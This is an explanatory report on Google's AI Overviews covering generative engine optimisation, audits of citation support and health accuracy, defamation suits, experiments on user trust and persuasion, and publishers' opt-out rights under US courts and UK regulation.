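Some publishers are trying to get AI systems to cite them more often, a practice that marketers call generative engine optimisation. Axios feeds likely questions to AI systems and tracks how often its journalism appears in the answers. Nobody has a reliable method yet, partly because the same question can bring up different sources each time. Shelby Blackley, who directs search strategy at the sports site The Athletic, told researchers that the industry has so little data that "it's actually annoying". Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers, says small outlets can appear in answers when they have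 information that few others do, especially about their own area. But Pew's 1% click rate on cited sources suggests that appearing in an answer seldom leads to a visit.

Publishers have underestimated how quickly search traffic would fall. In a Reuters Institute survey published at the start of 2026, 280 media leaders in 51 countries expected search referrals to fall by 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Chartbeat's sites lost 40% of their search referrals in the year to July.

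## Errors in AI Overviews

Few readers open the pages that an overview cites, so most of its mistakes go unnoticed. The first ones to attract wide attention were funny. Soon after the American launch, overviews suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks for nutrients. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) mentions both in a discussion of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false text.

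Google's model took both answers from the web. The glue came from an old joke on Reddit and the rocks from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Few people have written seriously about eating rocks, so a joke may be the closest match that search can find. The answers summarized their sources accurately but presented the jokes as advice. Google said afterwards that it had limited the use of satire and forum posts in overviews.

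Better sources would have prevented the glue answer, but a model can also misread a sound source. Aral and colleagues describe a case that researchers at the University of Washington found in an early version of Google's AI results. According to the answer, women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, but the study behind it had found the higher risk among women who decided against an abortion.

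### Checking claims against their sources

Xu and colleagues measured how often overviews appear and also checked their contents. Their 55,393 trending searches covered 19 subject categories and produced 7,583 overviews, which cited a median of eight pages each. They saved the overviews and the text of the cited pages. xAI's language model Grok 4.1 Fast then split each overview into an average of about 13 factual claims and compared each claim with all the pages the overview cited.

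| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of claims and did not address another 7.0%. For example, one overview described NASA's Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

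About 11% of claims lacked proper support. Because most overviews contain about a dozen claims, 58% of overviews included at least one unsupported claim. In 2.7% of overviews, the sources supported fewer than half of the claims.

Two annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 model labels they checked. But the model missed about one fact in six when it split the overviews into claims.

The larger weakness is that the program did not save pages from YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and similar platforms, which make up 14% of citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Another problem is that weather forecasts had often changed by the time the program fetched the pages. In the climate category, the sources supported only 48% of claims, although Google may well have given the right temperature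 at the time. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their error rate as an upper limit.

### Why unsupported does not mean false

The audit checked whether the cited pages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. An overview about the Coachella music festival stated that tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages mentioned. That claim may well be true, but it counts as unsupported. A faithful summary of the glue joke would count as "clear", because the source does recommend glue. The share of false claims could therefore be higher or lower than 11%.

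Xu and colleagues found that the share of supported claims was largely independent of the credibility of the cited sites. A credibility score rates a website's reputation, but the model can drop a condition, merge two articles or add a detail from its training data whichever site it uses. The overview got Artemis II's flight path wrong, for example, even though the page on the mission was right.

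### Whether overviews cite weaker sites

Researchers disagree about whether overviews cite less credible sites than ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues ran about 11,400 English queries, mostly from existing collections of real questions, in up to 243 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. They rated sites with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that classifies news outlets by credibility. Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search.

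Xu and colleagues found the opposite. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites, on which Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, and the other links on the same results pages averaged 0.611. They argue that the classes Aral and colleagues used were too coarse, but the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement, because the sites cited in overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

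The choice of ordinary results matters more. Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links on each results page, half of them to social media and video platforms. The gap disappears when they compare overviews with only the top links:

| Ordinary results included | Average score, overview sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
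| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

People mostly click on the top few results, so the first rows better reflect what a reader would otherwise have seen. On that comparison, overviews cite sites of about the same quality as ordinary search, or slightly worse. However, the scores cover only 60% of the overview citations and 49% of the other links. The two studies also used different queries and dates, and Google changed its models in between.

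The 29.8% of cited domains that were missing from the first page of results scored slightly higher than the cited domains that did appear there, and only 3% of the links to them led to social media or video platforms. Their absence from the first page is therefore not a sign of poor sources either.

Findings about small sites also conflict. Aral and colleagues found that overviews link more often than ordinary search to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the ten most cited sites received 30% of overview citations, while the ten most common sites in ordinary results received 55% of the links. The many social media links on the results pages probably explain much of this difference too.

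### Health answers

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported on health overviews that doctors and charities considered dangerous. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, although specialists recommend the opposite because patients struggle to keep their weight up. Others gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought their results were fine. Google replied that most of its overviews were accurate and linked to reputable sources. It later stopped showing overviews for some of the liver searches.

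The newspaper's examples can't show how common such errors are. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's overviews on 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which doctors have listed what an answer to each question should include and avoid. Google showed overviews for 96.4% of the questions in September 2026, although it says it holds overviews back on sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the doctors' lists. On a sample of HealthBench answers that doctors had also graded, the model's grades matched the doctors' slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched each other.

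The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost accuracy points mostly for missing content rather than false statements. For 94.9% of the 413 questions about possible emergencies, the overview advised the person to seek care with appropriate urgency.

For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 460 of these overviews (22.2%) contained such a claim, which is 13% of all the overviews graded.

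The cited pages also supported a much smaller share of statements than in the earlier audit. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, after correcting for a checking program that was stricter than human readers. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they had only 74 health overviews, mostly from short trending searches, whereas the median HealthBench question is 31 words long. They also split sentences into single facts, which are easier to support than whole statements.

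Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results. The Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sites. The cited pages scored lower on four of six quality measures, though the differences were small.

Support from the cited pages did not predict accuracy. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its training than on the retrieved pages, or write the answer first and then look for matching links. In either case, the links would not reliably show where the answer came from. The sources may also be out of date.

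These scores do not mean that 38% of overviews are right and the rest wrong. HealthBench was designed to test chatbots, and its lists reward longer answers than an overview usually gives. The main results still held for questions of 44 words or fewer, which are closer to what people type into a search engine.

Aral and colleagues found AI Overviews on 1% of Covid searches in late 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only half of the Covid overviews showed references, compared with 92% of overviews on other subjects. They link the increase to President Trump's executive order of January 2025 against efforts to police misinformation. But their measurements were almost a year apart, so they don't show when the increase happened, and Google was expanding overviews on most other subjects at the same time.

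### From an error rate to a daily total

In spring 2026 the *New York Times* reported a test of overviews by Oumi, a company that makes software for checking AI-written text. Estimates followed that overviews contain tens of millions of false statements a day. Such totals come from a simple multiplication:

wrong overviews per day = searches per day × share with an overview × share of those overviews that are wrong

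Aral and colleagues cite 16 billion Google searches a day. If 13.7% of them show an overview, as in the trending searches, people see about 2.2 billion overviews a day. If one in ten contained a false statement, about 220 million overviews a day would have errors. If 42% of searches showed an overview, as in the randomised experiment, the same error rate would give about 670 million. For 50 million overviews a day to have errors, only about one in 44 would need to be wrong at the lower share, or one in 134 at the higher.

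Tens of millions a day is therefore a modest estimate, but the method can easily mislead. Applying the one-in-ten rate to every search gives 1.6 billion errors a day, or 67 million an hour, which is too high because it includes searches that show no overview. Treating unsupported statements as false also inflates the total. Agnoli and colleagues report that sources supported 67% of statements in the Oumi test, but the other 33% were not necessarily false. The total also counts a film's wrong release year the same as dangerous medical advice.

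### Writing pages to be cited

Many of the sites that overviews draw on depend on visitors. Xu and colleagues found advertising on 50.6% of cited pages by matching page elements against a list used by ad blockers. The share ranged from 27% in travel and transport to 63% in hobbies and leisure. The overall figure is an undercount because their program did not open pages on social media and video platforms. Without those pages, the share is about 59%.

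A citation in an AI Overview brings a site few visits, but being left out may bring even fewer. A company with something to sell can benefit from a favourable mention even if nobody clicks. Site owners and such companies therefore have a reason to write pages that the model is likely to use, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO).

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from a 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. They rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how much of a generated answer drew on each version. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while repeating keywords, an old tactic for ranking higher in search, had little or no effect.

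The usual advice on getting cited in an overview follows from how Google builds one. A page first has to rank for the question or for one of the related searches the model sends out, so sites publish pages that answer narrow questions. The page then needs a passage the model can use, so writers put a complete answer in a sentence or two near the top, often with a figure or a named source. Companies also try to get mentioned on other sites, including forums and video platforms. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the four most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram.

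Some of these techniques improve pages, since readers also benefit from clear answers with sources. But the same techniques work for false information. A model may not be able to distinguish a sound statistic from one that a marketer invented to get cited. If it copies the invented figure accurately, an audit that checks whether sources support claims would label the claim "clear".

Google says that optimising for AI answers is still ordinary search engine optimisation, while Microsoft's guidelines for Bing use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO). Profound, a start-up that helps brands appear in AI answers, raised $96 million from investors in February 2026. Marketers have complained that tools for tracking such appearances are expensive and give inconsistent results.

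### Who answers for a false summary

In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. It covers a search engine that links to a false article. AI Overviews are different because Google's own model writes the text. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

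A German court has held Google directly liable for false claims in an AI Overview. When people searched for two Munich publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", the overview wrongly linked the companies to scams, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court treated the overview as an independent answer rather than a list of results, because it combined material from several sites into a structure that no single source had.

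Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this and called the overview "a self-contained statement", Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The judgment of 28 May 2026 orders Google to stop spreading the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in *Google to challenge German ruling*.

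The American cases have moved more slowly. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed customers cancelling contracts after reading on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that none of the pages Google cited contained the claims.

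The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's suit stronger than some earlier AI libel cases because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had taken too long to move it to federal court. The ruling did not address whether the overview was defamatory.

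American law sets a harder test for public figures, who must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, has to meet this test in Illinois. He alleges that an overview described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not say so. In the story, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so the model may have confused the two men.

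Google argued that ordinary users would not take an overview as fact, because a disclaimer warns them that AI can make mistakes. The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, finding that the two sides disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google's argument fits awkwardly with its public statement, quoted by Xu and colleagues, that overviews "generally don't hallucinate" in the way other language models might.

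Keene's best evidence of actual malice may be that he complained to Google. In his amended complaint of 14 October, he says that he told Google about the errors in May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that new false overviews appeared as late as September 2026. The Munich publishers also found a similar overview after they sent Google a legal warning. Google's model can generate a new version of the same error for a later search, unlike a newspaper article, which needs correcting only once. Courts will have to decide how much Google must do to prevent repeated errors once it knows about them.

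A Delaware case raises a similar question about Google's chatbots. The activist Robert Starbuck says he repeatedly warned Google that they were falsely accusing him of crimes, including sexual assault. In July, the court refused to dismiss his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). It applied Delaware's low standard for letting a case go forward and did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

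## Experiments on trust in AI answers

A wrong overview does harm only if someone believes it. Researchers have studied that belief in three ways. They have surveyed people about how much they trust AI answers, and they have run experiments that record what people do with an answer, such as adopting its view or opening one of its sources. A few experiments also test calibration, or whether people rely more on right answers than on wrong ones. These measures can give different results. Someone who reports little trust in AI can still go along with every answer, while a person who trusts it a great deal can be well calibrated if the answers they get are nearly always right.

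### What people say

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. It found that 65% came across the summaries at least sometimes. Of those who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. One in five found the summaries extremely or very useful. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers, which is unusual for a question about trust in information. By February 2026, 60% of adults said they read the summaries, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026).

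The University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week, and half of those who encountered such answers said they trusted them.

Of the people who saw these answers, 33% also said that they always or often clicked the links. Browsing records suggest that people click less often than that. If that third had clicked on just one overview in five, and nobody else had clicked at all, more than 6% of visits would have led to a cited source. Pew's panel clicked a cited source on 1% of visits. Chapekis and colleagues matched clicks only against the first three links in each overview, so they missed some, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The Reuters Institute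 itself warns that people's reports of their clicking may not match their behaviour.

The chatbot click figures in the institute's *Digital News Report 2026* are easy to misread. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of users trust AI-generated news and that "only 4 percent" regularly click through to the original sources. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, not just chatbot users, according to the journalism organisation iMEdD Lab, and only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. Among chatbot users, 42% say they always or often click through, as the investigative journalism network GIJN reports, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The 19% who say they regularly click through from search engines is also a share of all respondents, so part of the difference between 4% and 19% arises because fewer people get news from chatbots.

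### Links, labels and warnings

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how the presentation of an AI answer affects trust in it. In January 2024 they collected Google's AI answers to nine queries, on subjects from gun control to how often adults need vaccines. That spring, 4,927 American adults read all nine answers. The sample was recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The trust score is the average of these five ratings. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer with a friend.

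Li and Aral assigned each person at random to one of six groups. One group saw the plain AI answer without links. The others read the same words with one change:

| Change | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result, not AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours marking how certain each passage is | −0.16 | −0.18 |
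| Share of other users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how the AI works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The effects in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero, and the others are small. The gain from links is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the 0.04 difference behind that conclusion disappears in one of their checks. The difference in willingness to share is more robust. Their result on trust is consistent with the randomised experiment on clicks, where hiding overviews left users' ratings unchanged.

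The links raised trust even when some of them were bad. Each person in the links group saw seven answers, three of which, chosen at random, had one link replaced with a faulty one. Trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People gave the links some attention, spending about six seconds longer on each page than the group without links. They looked longest at the first answer, but a bad link there had no detectable effect on trust either.

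In five of the seven answers, however, the faulty link was broken. In the other two it opened a real page on an irrelevant subject, and for those the margin of error is about 0.13 points, larger than the gain from having links. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't notice dead links, but much weaker evidence on whether they notice working links that don't support the claim, which is the fault that audits of overviews have measured.

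Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. Aral and colleagues therefore describe these groups as more vulnerable to errors. These groups trusted AI answers less to begin with, so the links may partly have raised their trust to other people's level.

The colours lowered trust, and the drop was at least partly justified, because orange marked statements for which Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence. Green marked statements with a valid reference. When an answer showed only orange, trust fell by a further 0.34 points. Such warnings may help readers judge answers, but a company that wants people to trust its answers has little reason to add them.

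Two of Google's nine answers were wrong. The one on fighting inflation included advice for fighting deflation, such as raising government spending, and the one on vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a tetanus booster. People trusted the answer on gun control least, although it was not one of the two. The subject seems to have influenced their ratings more than the mistakes did.

### How a summary changes opinions

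Trust ratings don't show whether an answer changes what people think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 American adults looked at a mock search page about one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary of only the benefits or only the harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

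OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results, so they contained no new information. People then rated their attitude to the practice, their intention to follow it and their support for restricting it on six-point scales. The table shows how far each summary moved its readers towards the position it supported, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
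|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Policy view | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The shift in attitude is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group without a summary to roughly its 60th percentile. The paper's conclusion that summaries shift attitudes, intentions and policy support holds for summaries of harms. For summaries of benefits, only the effect on attitudes is clear, although the differences between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

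A summary of harms changed attitudes by about 0.26 points more when it appeared at the top of the page rather than the middle, but the trust people reported in it did not depend on its position. Asking people only about trust in a survey would therefore have missed the difference in influence.

Xu, Dash and colleagues made the summaries one-sided. Google's overviews on a disputed subject may well present both sides, so their effect may differ from what the experiment found. The mock results had invented sources and no working links, and people answered the questions immediately, so the effect may fade. The summaries of benefits were most persuasive to people who knew little about the topic, who are also the most likely to search for it.

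### Whether trust follows accuracy

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration directly. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue always for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

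Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely much more on the model that was always right than on the one that was always wrong. The first persuaded them 67% of the time and the second 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People relied heavily on the model from the beginning and became more cautious only when they saw it make mistakes.

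The first of the four experiments had only 123 participants, all students, and search products aren't designed to defend false answers. But people who can't recognise an adviser that is always wrong are unlikely to recognise one that is wrong one time in ten. Conversations were also much more persuasive than the model's answer alone. This matters for Google's move from overviews to the conversational AI Mode, although nobody has yet run the same test on either product.

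Outside the laboratory, people find out whether some answers were right but not others. Someone who relies on an overview for a shop's opening hours finds out on arriving, but someone who reads that a symptom is harmless may not find out for years, and may never connect the outcome with the answer.

### Who checks

People can get feedback sooner by opening a source. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants and recorded their use of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of clicking on references, about 12%, and of hovering over them, about 22%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants whose references were poor. Twelve students can't represent the public, but they had more reason to check than most people do, because their task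 was to judge accuracy.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested a chatbot with participants who could consult any source, and counted their visits to AI tools separately from visits to other sites. The distinction is useful because someone who checks a chatbot against an AI overview is comparing two generated answers, which may rest on the same page. The study found that over-reliance and under-reliance on the chatbot varied from person to person. It did not record what people read when they checked, so it can't show how often checking led them to the right answer.

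### How many errors readers catch

An example with invented rates shows what low rates of checking mean for errors. Suppose 1,000 people each read one AI answer, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Suppose that 50 readers open a source, and that a reader who opens one for a wrong answer discovers the mistake 60% of the time. In the remaining cases the source repeats the error or the reader overlooks it. Then

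errors caught = wrong answers × share of them that readers check × 0.6

If readers check 5% of answers at random, they check 5 of the 100 wrong ones and catch 3. The other 97 errors go unnoticed unless readers recognise them from their own knowledge. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Sources opened | Wrong answers checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers check at random | 50 | 5 | 3 |
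| Twice as many readers check at random | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Readers are four times as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one | 50 | about 15 | about 9 |
| Readers check only wrong answers | 50 | 50 | 30 |

A group of readers with some ability to sense wrong answers catches more errors than a group twice as large that checks at random. The experiments give little reason to expect readers to have this ability. Participants in Li and Aral's study didn't notice faulty links, and those in the study by Jones and colleagues couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one without feedback. Fluent writing makes wrong answers harder to spot because they read much like right ones.

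### When a quick answer is good enough

Ordinary search misleads people too. Li and Aral's participants trusted the same text about as much when they believed it was an ordinary search result. The audit by Xu and colleagues found that the sites overviews cite are about as credible as the top few ordinary results. People didn't check much before overviews either. In the click experiment, 54% of the searches where the browser extension hid the overview ended without a visit to an outside site.

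A page of links shows several sources side by side. Across 2.8 million results, Aral and colleagues found that AI answers varied less in content than ordinary results in every category of information. They also cite experiments in which people who used AI search asked for and read a narrower range of views. In the experiment with mock pages, everyone saw the same 12 results, so the change in opinion was in addition to any effect those results had.

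AI answers also save time. Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to ordinary search when the model was right. When it was wrong, people relied on it too much. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs. Checking is worth the effort when

chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

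With the invented rates above, a 30-second check is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse than losing 500 seconds, or about eight minutes (30 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6) = 500). An overboiled egg is roughly that bad, and the wrong dose of a medicine is far worse. So most people who accept a quick answer to a trivial question are behaving sensibly, and a low average rate of checking doesn't prove that they are careless.

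Many people in the Reuters Institute's survey said they check answers about health and politics. Pew's 1% click rate could be consistent with this. If one overview in 20 concerned something serious, and readers opened a source for a fifth of those and none of the others, the average would be 1%. Pew's published figures don't separate serious searches from trivial ones, and people who say they check also tend to overstate how often they click. Even careful readers have to guess how often health answers are wrong, and their experience with recipes and opening hours, where mistakes are soon noticed, is a poor guide.

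## Opting out of AI summaries in US courts and UK regulation

Publishers that lose readers to AI summaries may want to keep their pages out of them, but until June 2026 Google offered no way to do this without affecting their ordinary search listings. Several publishers asked American courts for help and lost. Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to provide an opt-out, and most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026.

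### One crawler for search and AI

Googlebot collects pages for Google's search index, and Google also uses those pages in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot, and to develop the models behind them. A site that blocks Googlebot to avoid AI answers therefore drops out of search too. If Google ran separate crawlers, a publisher could allow the search crawler and block the AI one.

Few publishers can realistically leave Google search. *Consultation* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that Google supplied 37% of online referrals to a group of news and press publishers, more than all other outside sources combined. Publishers could use narrower controls, but until 2026 each one either harmed their search listings or had no effect on AI Overviews.

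| Control | Ordinary search listing | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| "noindex" tag | Page disappears | Google does not use the page |
| "nosnippet" tag | Link stays but loses its descriptive text | Google does not use the page |
| Google-Extended | No change | No change (it covers the Gemini app and the training of future Gemini models) |
| Search Console switch, from June 2026 | No change | Google does not use the site |

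Snippet controls do not make a site disappear from Search, as a Google spokesperson told Digiday in 2025, but people use the text under a link to decide whether to click it. Google's own research found that showing less of a publisher's content, roughly as nosnippet does, cut traffic to publishers by 45%. Google published that figure in 2019 while campaigning against a European copyright law, so it had an interest in showing how much publishers gained from excerpts.

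A publisher that used nosnippet to keep its pages out of overviews could therefore have lost two to three times as much search traffic as the 15% to 19% that overviews removed in the randomised experiment. Google would probably still have shown an overview, based on other sites' pages.

Opting out through Google-Extended did not hurt publishers in search, but a few told the CMA that they had not used it because they were unsure how it worked. Sites blocked Google-Extended less often than GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. An internal document dated 12 April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched in the United States, shows that Google was already considering finer controls for search.

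### The missing publishers in the Google search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. The Justice Department, which had brought the case, then proposed remedies. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Digiday that one important proposal would separate Google's AI crawler from its search crawler.

Mehta ruled on the remedies in September 2025 and declined to give publishers a way to keep their pages out of Google's AI products. He had heard about the controls Google already offered, but "no testimony from a single publisher". He accepted that AI had created new difficulties for publishers, but wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it", as Radsch recounts. The case was about how Google had shut out rival search engines, so publishers were never its main focus.

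Radsch argues that the randomised experiment now supplies the evidence, too late for that case. It supplies only part of the evidence, because it shows that overviews reduce clicks to websites but not that publishers would regain those clicks by opting out one at a time. Radsch herself doubts that they would.

### An exchange without an agreement

Chegg, the homework-help company, and Penske, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, brought suits in 2025. Their main theory was coercive reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful firm trades with a partner only if the partner also supplies or buys something else, as when a supermarket chain stocks a farmer's vegetables only if the farmer buys its fertiliser. They argued that Google traded search traffic for publishers' content, and that once it began writing its own answers, publishers had to supply material for a product that competed with them or lose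 the traffic.

US antitrust law treats reciprocal dealing as a kind of agreement, so a plaintiff has to show that the two sides agreed to something. This was the weak point in Penske's and Chegg's claims against Google, which argued in November 2025 that neither company had even alleged such an agreement (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*).

Mehta agreed on 30 September 2026. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) reports his finding that the publishers had described no negotiated terms, commitments or communications in which both sides accepted a bargain. In his view, a search engine works this way, with Google's crawler fetching pages automatically and publishers hoping for visitors.

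This is a reasonable reading of a rule about agreements, but the result is awkward because a publisher that cannot negotiate has no evidence of negotiation. A company that haggles over terms is therefore easier to sue for reciprocal dealing than one that runs a crawler, posts a help page and gives publishers only the choice to accept its terms or leave.

Chegg and Penske also argued that Google was exploiting its search monopoly to obtain content for free. Mehta himself had found that Google held this monopoly, which gave them some advantage. But holding a monopoly is not illegal in itself, and a plaintiff must show that the company gained, kept or used its power in a way the law forbids. Mehta was sympathetic, and wrote of creators whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", though he suggested that the problem may lie outside antitrust law and suit Congress or regulators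 better, Rao reports. Chegg also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Google had unfairly kept a benefit at Chegg's expense, but this claim failed with the rest of its suit.

Mehta had dismissed an older case on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google*. The owners of the *Helena World Chronicle*, an Arkansas weekly, and Emmerich Newspapers, of Mississippi, sued Google in 2023, before AI Overviews existed, and wanted to represent other publishers in a class action. *Publishers lose Google case, for now* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the owners of dozens of newspapers joined them. They alleged that Google's monopolies had deprived them of profits and licensing fees and raised their costs.

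Their case was broader than Penske's. They accused Google of monopolising both search and online news through a range of practices, including its AI features. The "monopoly broth" in the title of Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026) refers to the theory that several acts can together violate antitrust law even if none would alone.

Mehta rejected the case on several grounds. The newspapers lacked standing to bring an antitrust claim because they had not shown that they took part in the market they said Google had restrained. They had also sued too late and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

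The point about standing could be a problem for other publishers. A newspaper supplies the pages that make search useful, usually without being paid, but it is neither a rival search engine nor a person searching. That role is hard to fit into a law about buyers, sellers and competitors.

### How Britain reached its requirement

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 avoids both difficulties. The CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in an activity and then set rules for it, called conduct requirements, without proving that anyone made an agreement. The CMA also counts publishers as users of Google's search service, so their standing is not in doubt.

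The CMA designated Google on 10 October 2025 and proposed a requirement on Google concerning publishers on 28 January 2026. Google had told the CMA that a new opt-out for AI features in search would involve "massive complexity". On 18 March 2026, it announced that it was developing one.

The CMA imposed the final requirement, its first on any company, on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must:

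- let publishers withhold their pages from the training and grounding of its AI, both in search and in products such as the Gemini app
- offer the opt-out from grounding in search for whole directories of a site and, from March 2027, for single pages
- give publishers clear figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a way to reach them
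- not penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking their pages lower in the rest of search

The requirement applies to AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, wherever the publisher is. A Canadian travel blog can therefore keep its pages out of overviews that British users see, but a British newspaper has no right under the requirement to keep its pages out of overviews that Americans see. The CMA gave foreign publishers the same options partly so that a site that opts out does not lose readers to rivals that cannot opt out. The requirement runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

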